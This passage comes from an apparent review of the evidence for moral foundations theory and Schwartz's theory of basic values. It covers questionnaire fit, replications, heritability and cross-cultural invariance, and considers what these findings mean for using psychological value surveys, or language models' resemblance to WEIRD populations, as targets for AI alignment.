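| + a factor for scoring high on everything | 232 | 0.971 | 0.033 |

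The final model has seven foundations. Care and fairness are unchanged, loyalty divides into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan" (family and community), purity divides into purity and sanctity, and authority narrows to hierarchy. The two extra foundations raise the CFI by only 0.018, while allowing for item format raises it by 0.064, as much as going from two factors to five. The model fits well mostly because it accounts for response habits, politics and broad clusters, so its good fit is weak evidence that there are seven foundations. It also needs more than twice as many parameters as the five-factor model. Zakharin and Bates had set a threshold of 0.95 for a third fit measure, which penalizes complexity more. The model scored slightly below that threshold in the British sample (0.941) and just above it in this one (0.951).

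Harper and Rhodes gave the questionnaire to 428 British people, recruited largely through social media, after adding nine items on liberty, a sixth foundation that some of the theorists had proposed. A standard statistical check suggested five factors, but they kept only three, which they called traditionalism, compassion and liberty, because the other two were thin and they wanted a short, coherent questionnaire. In a new sample of 322 people, the three-factor model had a CFI of 0.77, which rose to 0.87 after they dropped the items that fit worst. The five-factor model scored 0.73 with all of its items still in place, so comparing that score with 0.87 exaggerates the three-factor model's advantage.

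The correlations in this second sample are more informative than the contest between models. Loyalty and authority scores correlated at 0.73. Noise keeps even two measures of the same construct from correlating perfectly, and the standard correction divides by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

0.73 / √(0.74 × 0.79) ≈ 0.95

The same correction raises the correlation between care and fairness from 0.59 to 0.93. In these British answers, loyalty was therefore hardly distinguishable from authority, or care from fairness. The correlation between care and authority, however, was only 0.19.

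That pattern explains much of the disagreement. People's answers show one large division, between concern for individuals and concern for the group and its order, and several finer ones of varying strength. Analysts who want a short description settle on about two factors, while those who want to explain every covariance keep adding more. The original team compared the five-factor model with simpler ones, and it generally fits better. But it doesn't fit the full MFQ well by ordinary standards, which is the test critics applied.

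### Liberals and conservatives

The political claim has had a proper replication. In the original study, 1,548 people rated the 15 relevance items. Conservatives gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity (a correlation of 0.25 with being on the right), while liberals gave more weight to care and fairness (−0.21). *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the study with almost 7,000 people in many countries and found correlations of 0.14 and −0.13. Both differences are real but a little over half their original size. The median effect in SCORE, the replication programme described earlier, also started at 0.25 but shrank to 0.10, so this finding held up better than most. Still, at a correlation of 0.14, political position accounts for only about 2% of the variation in people's scores.

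Moral foundations theory "does not replicate well" among Black Americans, according to a study led by Don Davis and Kenneth Rice and reported by the psychology news site PsyPost. In two samples, the link between conservatism and the group-centred foundations was weaker for Black participants than for white ones. The questionnaire also lacked scalar invariance between the two groups, so their average scores can't be safely compared. A later meta-analysis, which Zakharin and Bates cite, found correlations close to zero between the foundations and political orientation in Black samples.

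The wording of the items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) creates some of the political difference. Harper and Rhodes describe an experiment in which the psychologists Voelkel and Brandt changed whom the items were about. When the items asked about loyalty to a labour union instead of a country, liberals endorsed loyalty strongly. Conservatives may be less attached to loyalty itself than to the things the MFQ asks people to be loyal to. An AI developer who took "conservatives value loyalty more" as a general truth would be overgeneralizing from questions about loyalty to particular things, such as one's country.

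### Experiments on disgust

Haidt and his colleagues connect purity to disgust, an emotion that probably evolved to keep people away from disease. If disgust directly affects moral judgement, then a foul taste or smell should make people condemn others more harshly, even when it has nothing to do with the offence. In a well-known experiment from 2011, 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral and then judged six wrongdoings. The bitter drink seemed to make their judgements harsher.

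*Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports eleven replications with 1,137 participants. The effects were smaller than in the original study, some were in the opposite direction, and every confidence interval in the combined analyses included zero. One analysis did find harsher judgements after the bitter drink than after the neutral one. But if disgust was responsible, judgements should also have been harsher after the bitter drink than after the sweet one, and they were not.

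Meta-analyses disagree about experiments of this kind. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to −0.01 after a correction for the tendency to publish positive results. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) found an effect of 0.40 in 101 studies.

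Landy's estimate is the better guide to whether disgust causes harsher judgements. Salvo and colleagues used only published studies, and 40 of their 101 measured how easily people are disgusted without inducing any disgust. In the other 61, the effect was 0.30. It was zero in studies that had people wash or think about cleanliness, 0.05 in those that used dirty surroundings, and 0.41 in those that used tastes, smells, images or other sensory stimuli. Their tests for publication bias found little, but such tests are hard to interpret when results vary as much as these did. The effect was 0.43 in Western samples and only 0.06 in Eastern ones, which is a problem for the view that the mechanism is universal.

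Easily disgusted people tend to be stricter moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, put the correlation at 0.23, from 512 estimates and 72,443 people. But the link may not be specific to disgust. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2017) reports that people sensitive to many other feelings also give more extreme judgements, and not only about morality. This removes one of the more striking reasons to think that a disgust mechanism produces concern about purity, though it doesn't refute the idea that some people have that concern.

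### Stability and heritability

If the foundations are innate dispositions that shape people's politics, they should be fairly stable over time. The political scientist Kevin Smith and colleagues tested this in 2016 with Australian twins who had answered questions about the foundations twice, about two years apart. Because the participants were twins, the researchers could also estimate heritability, the share of variation between people that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so identical twins should be more alike on a heritable trait. Smith and colleagues found substantial change over time and little evidence of heritability.

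Haidt had written a signed review of an earlier version of the paper for a journal in 2014, and he posted it when the study came out. He praised the design but argued that the study had barely measured the foundations. The first wave used only two items per foundation, all in the relevance format, and his team had dropped three of the ten from the MFQ because they performed badly. In his website data, the average alpha was 0.74 for the full questionnaire and 0.53 for these ten items.

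A rough calculation supports him on stability. The second wave used the 20-item MFQ, with an average alpha of 0.71 in the same data. Even a foundation that had not changed at all would then show a correlation of only about √(0.53 × 0.71) ≈ 0.61 between the two waves. Smith and colleagues had defended the short measure by showing that its scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with scores from the 20-item version. But the longer version contained the same items. Haidt generated columns of random digits, averaged two of them, averaged those two with two more, and got a correlation of 0.74. (The expected value is 0.71.)

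Haidt's alphas come from his own website, though, not from the twins, whose answers had looked more reliable than his figures imply. He attributed the difference to the relevance format. His objection is also weaker against the heritability result, because the second wave used a version of the questionnaire that he reluctantly accepts. He concluded that the study could show nothing about stability and little about heritability.

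Zakharin and Bates later analysed two twin samples totalling 2,020 people. They modelled measurement error and estimated that genes accounted for 49% of the variation in broad concern for individuals and 66% of the variation in broad concern for the group. Only care, fairness and purity showed genetic influences of their own beyond these. The earlier null result therefore probably came from poor measurement, but the heritable traits look more like the two broad clusters than five separate foundations.

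Neither result settles whether the foundations are innate. Heritability concerns differences between people, so a trait everyone is born with can have almost none. Nearly all children are born with ten fingers, for example, and most adults with fewer lost them in accidents. A trait can also be heritable without being innate. Genes influence how religious people are, but nobody is born with a religion. The MFQ can't provide evidence of innateness, which would have to come from infants, other primates or how children learn moral rules. Salvo and colleagues go further and say that the innateness of the foundations has no empirical support.

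Harper and Rhodes quote a 2019 study in which Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith concluded that political orientation is more stable than the moral foundations and more likely to be their cause than their effect. Haidt's point about measurement applies here too, because noisier scores always look less stable. Still, the labour-union experiment is independent evidence that politics has some influence on MFQ answers.

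### The 2023 revision

Atari and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They acknowledge that the five-factor model fell well short of conventional thresholds even in the studies that favoured it, and that care and fairness scores were especially unreliable outside WEIRD populations. Their MFQ-2 has new items, all of them statements to rate, which removes the difference between the two formats.

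They also split fairness into equality and proportionality, the distinction missing from Münker's list. Somebody can value both, for example by thinking that harder workers deserve higher pay while also wanting the government to reduce inequality. Proportionality goes with loyalty, authority and purity, so part of what used to be a liberal foundation is now in the conservative group. Anyone with a dataset of texts already labelled "fairness" also can't tell from the label which kind was meant.

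Atari and colleagues developed and tested the questionnaire on 25 populations, each in its own language. They report that it has good reliability and validity and predicts better than the original MFQ. The main test had 3,902 people in 19 populations, an average of about 205 in each, which is a small sample for checking a 36-item questionnaire within any one country. They compared populations with a method that requires only approximate invariance.

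Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) report in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* that researchers have since validated translations in Poland and Italy. Their paper is a plan for a study of about 1,200 Germans, published before any data collection. They expect they may have to adjust the six-factor model to make it fit, as earlier validations did, and they will check any changes on a held-out half of the sample. They will also test a seven-factor version, because a recent validation found that loyalty divides into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country.

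Zakharin and Bates had found nearly the same split in the old questionnaire. A split that appears in two different sets of items is less likely to be an accident of wording. If the split is real, the revised list also has the wrong number of foundations, though the MFQ-2 is still clearly the better instrument.

### Two rival theories

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues think the search for separate moral foundations is a mistake. They argue that all moral judgement is about harm, and that people who condemn something apparently harmless, such as a private sexual act, see a victim in it. In experiments published in 2014, people perceived victims in supposedly victimless wrongs, and thinking about such wrongs automatically brought harm to mind. On this view, liberals and conservatives share a single moral concern but disagree about who or what gets hurt.

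The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is poorly suited to testing whether purity is distinct from perceived harm. Its care items measure how much people mind suffering, not where they see it. Two people could mind it equally while only one of them believes that pornography damages souls. The correlation of only 0.27 between care and purity scores in Harper and Rhodes's second sample therefore doesn't show that purity is distinct from perceived harm. Gray's experiments also can't easily show that perceived harm comes before condemnation, because people who already condemn an act may then look for a victim.

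Oliver Scott Curry's theory, morality-as-cooperation, has more categories than moral foundations theory. It derives seven moral domains from problems of cooperation: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Purity isn't on the list, and neither is care as a general concern. Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for these behaviours and found that people regarded them as good in practically every recorded case. This is better evidence of universality than the MFQ has provided for the moral foundations, because it doesn't depend on students answering translated questionnaires. It shows that cooperation is widely considered moral, but it doesn't show that morality is limited to cooperation. Many societies also have rules about food, sex and the dead.

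Curry and colleagues tested the MFQ on 1,042 British people and rejected it because its CFI was only 0.91, even after they allowed for its two formats. Their own questionnaire has a scale for each domain. Both questionnaires may be poor predictors of conduct. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* used the MFQ in two studies and Curry's questionnaire in a third, and it treats the weak link to everyday behaviour as a problem for general moral values of any kind.

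### How each claim stands

The best supported of the five claims is that people have more than one moral concern. One-factor models of the MFQ fit worse than models with more factors, and care for individuals and concern for the group's order repeatedly appear as separate factors across samples. Gray's theory is still a plausible alternative explanation of why people condemn what they do, but describing what they say they care about requires at least two dimensions.

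The evidence for the specific list of foundations is much weaker. Five is probably the wrong number, as the theory's creators now agree, and six may not hold up either. Care and the group-centred cluster are fairly well supported. The evidence is weakest for the boundaries between loyalty, authority and purity, so a developer who scores each one separately in a target is relying on distinctions that some populations' answers barely support.

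Innateness is unproven. The better twin evidence fits the claim, but it would also fit many theories on which children learn their morals.

People in many cultures recognize concerns like those in moral foundations theory, and Atari and colleagues claim little more than that about universality. The stronger claim is that the same five constructs underlie moral judgement everywhere and that the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures them everywhere. That claim has failed most of the tests that could have refuted it.

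The difference between liberals and conservatives is real but small. It is weaker among Black Americans, and it depends partly on who or what the loyalty questions are about.

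## The test record of Schwartz's theory of basic values

Schwartz's theory lists values and also predicts how they relate to one another, which gives researchers more to test than a list of foundations does. He defines values as broad goals that guide people across many situations. In his account, ten such goals follow from all people's needs as organisms, their need to coordinate with others, and the need for their groups to survive. The table lists the ten in their order around the circle, so universalism, in the last row, is also next to self-direction, in the first.

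| Value | Goal | A person the PVQ describes | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Likes to make his own decisions | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Looks for adventures and takes risks | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Seeks every chance to have fun | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Wants people to admire what he does | Self-enhancement |
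| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Wants money and expensive things | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Wants a strong state that can defend its citizens | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Follows rules even when nobody is watching | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Follows the customs of his family or religion | Conservation |
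| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Wants to help the people around him | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Wants everyone to have equal opportunities | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values share a motive, so one action can serve both. Somebody who works late to win a promotion is pursuing both achievement and power. Opposite values conflict, so the same person may have no time for a friend who needs help. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence.

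The number ten matters less to the theory than AI papers suggest. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, compare the values to the colour circle and call their division into ten "an arbitrary convenience". Finding seven or fifteen values therefore doesn't refute the theory, but finding them in the wrong order would count against it. This is awkward for a developer whose target has exactly ten numbers, because the theory doesn't require a division into ten.

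### What "conflict" means in the answers

PVQ respondents rate how similar they are to the people described in the questionnaire, which never mentions values. Four of the six answer options express some similarity and only two express none, because most people find most values desirable. Many respondents still say they are similar to nearly everyone described, so researchers often centre the scores, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did for their user profiles.

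Centring creates some of the negative correlation that the theory predicts between opposing values. If four scores always add up to zero and vary equally, the correlations between them must average −1/3, even when people answer at random. In *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) analysed 376 samples from 104 countries and found that opposing groups of values correlated negatively in every sample. The correlation between openness and conservation was never weaker than −0.45, so centring can't easily explain it. The correlation between self-enhancement and self-transcendence was as weak as −0.26 in some samples, which centring alone could produce.

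When ratings were not centred on each person's average, almost all the correlations between values were positive, even between opposing values, though their rank order was similar to that of the centred correlations. The positive correlations partly reflect people's habit of agreeing, but they also mean that the circle describes priorities. People who care a lot about achievement rank benevolence lower than others do, but they aren't necessarily against it.

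### How researchers draw the circle

Most of the evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling. A researcher correlates every item with every other, and a program places the items as points on a flat map, with strongly correlated items close together. Schwartz's first tests used a version called smallest space analysis, in which only the ranking of the correlations counts. If three pairs of items correlate at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the program looks for a map with the first pair closest together and the third furthest apart. It would look for the same map if the correlations were 0.2, 0 and −0.2. As Rudnev and colleagues point out, neighbours on the map may therefore be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

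The researcher then draws lines on the map to mark a region for each value, but these lines are weak evidence that the values are distinct. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013), in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, call the choice between one region for universalism and three "subjective and arbitrary". Two noisy items that measure the same construct will also appear as separate points, with room for a line between them. Confirmatory factor analysis is the stricter test because it accounts for that noise when estimating how closely two values correlate.

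Scaling tests the order of the values, which an ordinary factor model ignores, so the two methods can give conflicting results for the same answers without either being wrong.

### Seven values in the European Social Survey

Multidimensional scaling and factor analysis gave different results on data from the European Social Survey. In 2002 and 2003, nearly 40,000 people aged 15 and over in 20 countries answered the survey's 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The samples were random and about two-thirds of people answered orally, so the survey did not depend on students or confident readers. Scaling gave each of the ten values its own region in 15 countries and merged only one pair of values in each of the other five. Factor analyses by Davidov and colleagues could separate only five to eight values per country.

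For the comparison across countries, researchers merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. They also added five paths for items that reflected a second value. This seven-value model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.91. Making the loadings equal across countries hardly changed the fit, but also making the intercepts equal reduced the CFI to 0.82, so the researchers couldn't compare averages across the whole set of countries.

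Davidov and colleagues merged 61 pairs of values in individual countries, and 59 of those pairs were neighbours on the circle. They count this in the theory's favour, and it does support the order of the values. It is less reassuring for anyone building an alignment target, because merging universalism with benevolence removes the distinction between concern for people close to oneself and concern for everyone else.

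The next round of the survey covered 25 countries, and the seven-value model no longer fit them all. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, could treat the loadings as equal only after cutting the set to 14 countries. He had more success comparing the two rounds within each country, finding scalar invariance in each of 19 countries, although he had to change the model for ten of them.

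Saris and colleagues blamed the items. Schwartz had chosen them to cover every part of a broad definition, so items for the same value could differ considerably. For example, one power item is about being rich, which many people may regard as a sign of success. Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012) checked this in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, using answers to the 40-item version from a representative sample of 1,966 Germans. The item about being rich did load on achievement as well as power. The problem was bigger for universalism, whose items about society correlated with benevolence (0.69) almost as strongly as with universalism's own items about the environment (0.70).

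### Splitting the values instead of merging them

If a broad value contains a mixture of items, some of them will overlap with its neighbour, so narrower values might separate better. Cieciuch and Schwartz tried narrower values in *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (2012), using answers from 10,439 Poles. They distinguished 15 values by splitting five of the original ten, such as security, which became national and personal security. Saris and colleagues also arrived at 15. Beierlein and colleagues separated 11, using items from an experimental questionnaire and keeping only one aspect of each value.

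These results are a good answer to the claim that the values must be merged, but they also change what the labels mean. A version of achievement that leaves out half the original definition may be easier to tell apart from power, though it is narrower than the value Schwartz first described.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) then expanded the theory from ten values to nineteen in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. They split six of the ten and added humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image. In 15 samples from ten countries, totaling 6,059 people, they could tell the nineteen apart. The best argument for splitting is that the parts predict different things. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued a stable society were more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, while valuing one's own safety made no difference. An alignment target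 with a single number for security can't represent that distinction.

The largest test of the refined theory is by Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), who collected answers to the final 57-item version from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They fitted a separate model for each higher-order group of values, because opposing values complicate a single large model. The self-transcendence model, which includes two kinds of benevolence and three of universalism, met every standard of fit in 48 of the 49 groups. That is the strongest evidence that the merging in the European Social Survey was due to its short questionnaire. The self-enhancement model met every standard in only 22 groups, but passed in all 49 after Schwartz and Cieciuch added terms for items with similar wording and items that reflected a second value.

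This test was easier to pass than it sounds, because it required a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.90, while critics of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire asked for 0.95. A model of three to six values also can't show whether those values overlap with others outside the model, and it can fit well even if two of its values correlate at 0.95.

Reliability was good for the four broad groups of values, with an alpha above 0.70 for each group in every culture. Alpha averaged 0.76 across the ten original values, compared with 0.57 for the version in the European Social Survey. It averaged 0.70 across the nineteen narrow values but was only 0.47 for humility.

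Schwartz and Cieciuch then tested all 49 cultural groups together. The table gives the CFI at each level of measurement invariance, including the two extra terms they added for self-enhancement.

| Higher-order group | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
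| Self-enhancement | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.820 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch allowed the comparative fit index (CFI) to fall by about 0.01 at each step of the invariance test. Three of the models roughly pass at the metric level and self-enhancement comes fairly close, but all four fail badly at the scalar level, which is required for comparing averages. The questionnaire therefore doesn't support ranking the 49 groups by benevolence, which matters for anyone using survey averages as national targets. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected this, and suggest that smaller sets of countries, or the more lenient approximate test, may still permit comparisons of averages.

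The circle itself did very well: in the pooled data, the nineteen values appeared in exactly the predicted order, out of about three quadrillion possible orders. This is less surprising than it sounds, because many neighbours were parts of the same original value, and Schwartz and colleagues had studied maps from 344 earlier samples while drawing up the refined list. The order was still a real prediction, and the data that confirmed it were new.

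### A flatter circle in poorer countries

The circle also has two diagonal oppositions. The first sets a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) against a personal focus (self-enhancement and openness). The second sets growth (openness and self-transcendence) against self-protection (conservation and self-enhancement). Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each culture's map with the average map. All 49 cultures matched it closely on the social–personal dimension, but only 40 did on the growth–protection dimension. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not match on growth–protection, and the match was generally worse in less developed societies.

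Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz had already found in 2011 that European countries deviated more from the circle the less developed they were, and concluded that it fits "somewhat less well" there. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, thought "somewhat" was far too mild. They estimated how much of the variance in people's answers each diagonal of the circle accounted for in 98 samples from 33 countries. The opposition between growth and protection accounted for 22% in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008, which makes the circle there practically a line. It accounted for less than 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. The social–personal opposition never accounted for less than 10%.

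Part of the flattening may come from how people answer surveys. In the same analysis, the tendency to give similar ratings to everything accounted for 12 to 32% of the variance and was strongest where the growth–protection opposition was weakest. Rudnev and colleagues reply that they found the same pattern with three different questionnaires, and that a single measurement bias is unlikely to affect all three. This weakens the objection, but all three questionnaires ask people to rate things they mostly approve of, so they could share the bias.

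Their results also qualify the claim that neighbours on the circle are compatible. Conservation and self-enhancement are neighbouring groups, yet they correlated negatively in nearly every sample. Beierlein and colleagues likewise found a correlation of −0.74 between power and security, which are also neighbours. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose Schwartz's theory partly because the circle encodes trade-offs between values, but the actual trade-offs depend on the country and can't be reliably inferred from the circle's shape alone.

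Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the 57-item version to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, more than half of them under 18. The four higher-order groups were arranged as expected, but the two halves of benevolence were on opposite sides of the map. Caring was with self-transcendence, while dependability lay between self-enhancement and conservation. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people see being trustworthy as a duty and as a condition of success. They report that Schwartz and Cieciuch's Chinese data show the same displacement, which makes noise a less likely explanation, even though the dependability items had an alpha of only 0.55. If the displacement is real, averaging the two halves into one benevolence score would hide a difference that matters to the people answering.

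Wang and colleagues could compare the averages of men and women, but not those of different age groups, because scalar invariance did not hold across ages. So averages may not be comparable even within one country and language.

### From values to behaviour

Davidov and colleagues list studies in which Schwartz's values predicted political preferences. In Italy's 2001 election, voters on the right put more weight on security and power, while voters on the left put more on universalism and benevolence. In Israel in 1988, where religion was the central issue, tradition and self-direction divided the parties. Which values mattered depended on what the election was about, so no fixed rule translates a person's value profile into choices.

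Most of the other studies on their list are about attitudes towards subjects such as war, human rights and immigration. People who say they care for nature unsurprisingly also have green opinions, since the two questionnaires contain nearly the same questions. These studies give less reason to expect benevolence scores to predict who helps a neighbour at an inconvenient time.

How well values predict attitudes also varies between countries. In rich countries, self-transcendence is more strongly linked to welcoming attitudes towards immigrants than it is in poor ones. Rudnev and colleagues think this is because, in poorer countries, people who score high on self-transcendence tend to score low on openness, and the two effects partly cancel out. If they're right, a model that learned from Western data what a high universalism score implies could misjudge users elsewhere.

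### How the two theories compare

Schwartz's theory has a better record than Moral Foundations Theory, but its lead is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers. Five-factor models of the full Moral Foundations Questionnaire had CFIs of 0.68 to 0.88, below even the lenient minimum of 0.90. But those models covered all five foundations at once, while the test in 49 cultural groups covered only a few of Schwartz's values at a time. The seven-value model from the European Social Survey is a fairer comparison, and its CFI only just reached 0.91 after several additions to the model.

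The gap between the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) and the moral foundations questionnaire is clearer on invariance, or whether a questionnaire measures the same things in different groups. The PVQ's loadings, which show how strongly each item is tied to the value it is meant to measure, were close to equal across 49 very different cultural groups. The loadings of the moral foundations items differed between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies and other societies. Neither questionnaire supports comparing averages across many countries.

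Schwartz also predicted the order of the values around the circle. This prediction could easily have been wrong, but it was mostly right. Moral foundations theory has nothing quite like it. But Schwartz is an author of most of the studies that tested his theory, including several that reported its difficulties. Strack and Dobewall worked without him, as did Wang and colleagues. Both groups found the broad oppositions he predicted, but also larger departures from the circle than he describes in his summaries.

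The opposition between social and personal values is the best-supported part of the theory, and it appears in both rich and poor countries. The circular order of the values is well supported on average, but the contrast between growth and protection nearly disappears in some countries. Evidence for the finer values depends on enough well-chosen survey items, and it doesn't favour a division into ten values over one into seven or nineteen. An alignment target with four numbers, one for each higher-order group, therefore has firmer support than one with ten, although it would not distinguish benevolence from universalism.

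Psychologists seem to prefer Schwartz's theory, while AI researchers seem to prefer moral foundations theory. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of research methods, found 34 articles that used Schwartz's theory and ten that used moral foundations. In Vida and colleagues' review of work on morality in language technology, moral foundations theory was far more common.

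## Narrow samples and comparisons between countries

Moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory are meant to describe people everywhere, but most of psychology's evidence comes from a small part of the world. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, coined the term WEIRD for the people who live there. They cite a count showing that, in papers in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States. In a leading journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

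Henrich and colleagues argue that people differ across societies and that WEIRD people are often at one end of the human range, so relying on samples of them can mislead. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines can make the lines look unequal. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari weren't fooled. In a game where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, American adults gave away nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia.

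The evidence on moral reasoning is more relevant to alignment. In Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, people progress from thinking about consequences for themselves, through the rules of their society, to abstract principles of justice and rights. A review of studies from 27 countries found the highest level in every urban Western sample and in none of the small-scale societies. Professors at Kuwait University scored lower than typical Western adults. Their scores seem more likely to reflect a scale that ranks a Western style of argument highest than moral immaturity.

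Henrich and colleagues deliberately left personal values out of their critique, because researchers already expect those to vary. They also list findings that did recur widely, such as the same five personality factors in most of 51 countries. Their paper therefore gives a reason to test Schwartz's circle outside the West, but no evidence against the circle. Researchers have since tested it there on a large scale. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, add that people in different societies may play economic games differently because they interpret the situation differently. Two people with the same sense of fairness could play differently if one thinks the game is a test of generosity and the other thinks it's a windfall.

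Psychology's samples have changed slowly since then. According to *Accelerating the science and practice of psychology beyond WEIRD biases*, when the original count was repeated for 2014 to 2018, up to 93% of participants were still from WEIRD societies, though the American share of samples had fallen to 62%. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023. Of these, 67.6% were Western and 1.2% African. Another 13.1% came from papers that didn't specify a country, and Petrutiu and colleagues suspect many of those were Western too. Only 19% of the samples consisted entirely of students, but 37% came from online crowdsourcing platforms, whose users tend to be younger and more educated than other people in their countries.

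Authorship has changed faster. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* reports that the share of articles with at least one author from a non-WEIRD country rose from 12% in 2010 to 43.7% in 2020, but these figures don't show whom those authors studied.

### Theories and ratings from narrow groups

If psychologists build a theory on a narrow group of people, its categories may fit only that group. An evaluator trained on Kohlberg's levels would mark down an answer that advises a user to keep a promise out of duty to her family, even if a perfectly representative sample of humanity had chosen the alignment target. Schwartz's theory is less exposed to this problem because researchers have tested it widely, though in China one of the two parts of benevolence appeared on the wrong side of the theory's circle of values.

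The people whose answers or ratings supply the numbers can also be a narrow sample. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's value profiles came from US adults, and three people with psychology degrees settled the disputed labels in Value FULCRA. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Which Humans?* that societies also disagree about what counts as harmful or offensive, so the raters who steer a chatbot away from harmful text apply their own norms. Recruiting a wider range of people can fix a problem with the ratings, but not categories that were wrong from the start.

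### How close models come to WEIRD populations

*Which Humans?* was an early attempt to find out whose answers a language model's answers resemble. Atari, Xue and their co-authors put questions from the World Values Survey, which asks adults around the world about subjects such as family, religion, trust and politics, to OpenAI's GPT and sampled 1,000 responses to each. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations from the survey's seventh wave (2017 to 2022). GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant nations tended to be less similar to GPT (r = −0.70), and distance accounted for about half of the variation in similarity.

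They also gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two belong together. WEIRD people tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

"WEIRD" combines five features that tend to occur together. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate them by comparing GPT-3.5 Instruct, an old model by then, with 64 countries and territories on 47 questions. National wealth best predicted a close match, followed by being Western. The other three features did not clearly improve the prediction. The model represented East Asia and Russia fairly well. A developer who adds Japanese and Korean raters to an American team may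 therefore still miss people in poor countries, whom models represent worst.

Telling the model to imitate the average resident of a particular country brought its answers somewhat closer to that country's and reduced but didn't remove the advantage of rich and Western countries. Switching languages doesn't solve the problem either. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied with the language of the question, but the variation didn't preserve the moral differences between countries, and the model still matched WEIRD countries best.

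In the largest comparison so far, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 106 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in the same space as about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents, with one dimension for each of Schwartz's ten values. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their nearest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from a difference in averages, and the rest from a difference in how widely the answers varied.

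This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because a model can fail to match WEIRD populations closely and still be closer to them than to others. *Which Humans?* had already found that GPT stood apart from every human population on two of the main dimensions of the paper's data. If Zhang and colleagues are right, "biased towards WEIRD values" describes the direction in which models lean but is little guide to how well they represent Americans.

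The size of the distance is uncertain, partly because it depends on how Zhang and colleagues mapped the survey's questions onto Schwartz's values. They also questioned the models in 625 scenarios that varied conditions such as economic pressure and social hierarchy, whereas people had answered an ordinary survey, so the scenarios may have produced some of the distance. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) summarizes recent work and notes that survey tests of a model's culture can also be unstable.

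### Targets for whole countries

An obvious remedy is to give each country its own target, and the World Values Survey is the natural source. It interviews nationally representative samples, mostly at home, so it avoids the dependence on students that Henrich and colleagues criticized.

Representative samples don't make answers comparable between countries, and a national average may describe few of a country's people. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the survey's respondents by their values, they found five broad types, and countries differed mainly in how common each type was. If half a country prizes adventure and the other half avoids it, a model trained on the average would give adventure moderate weight and suit neither half.

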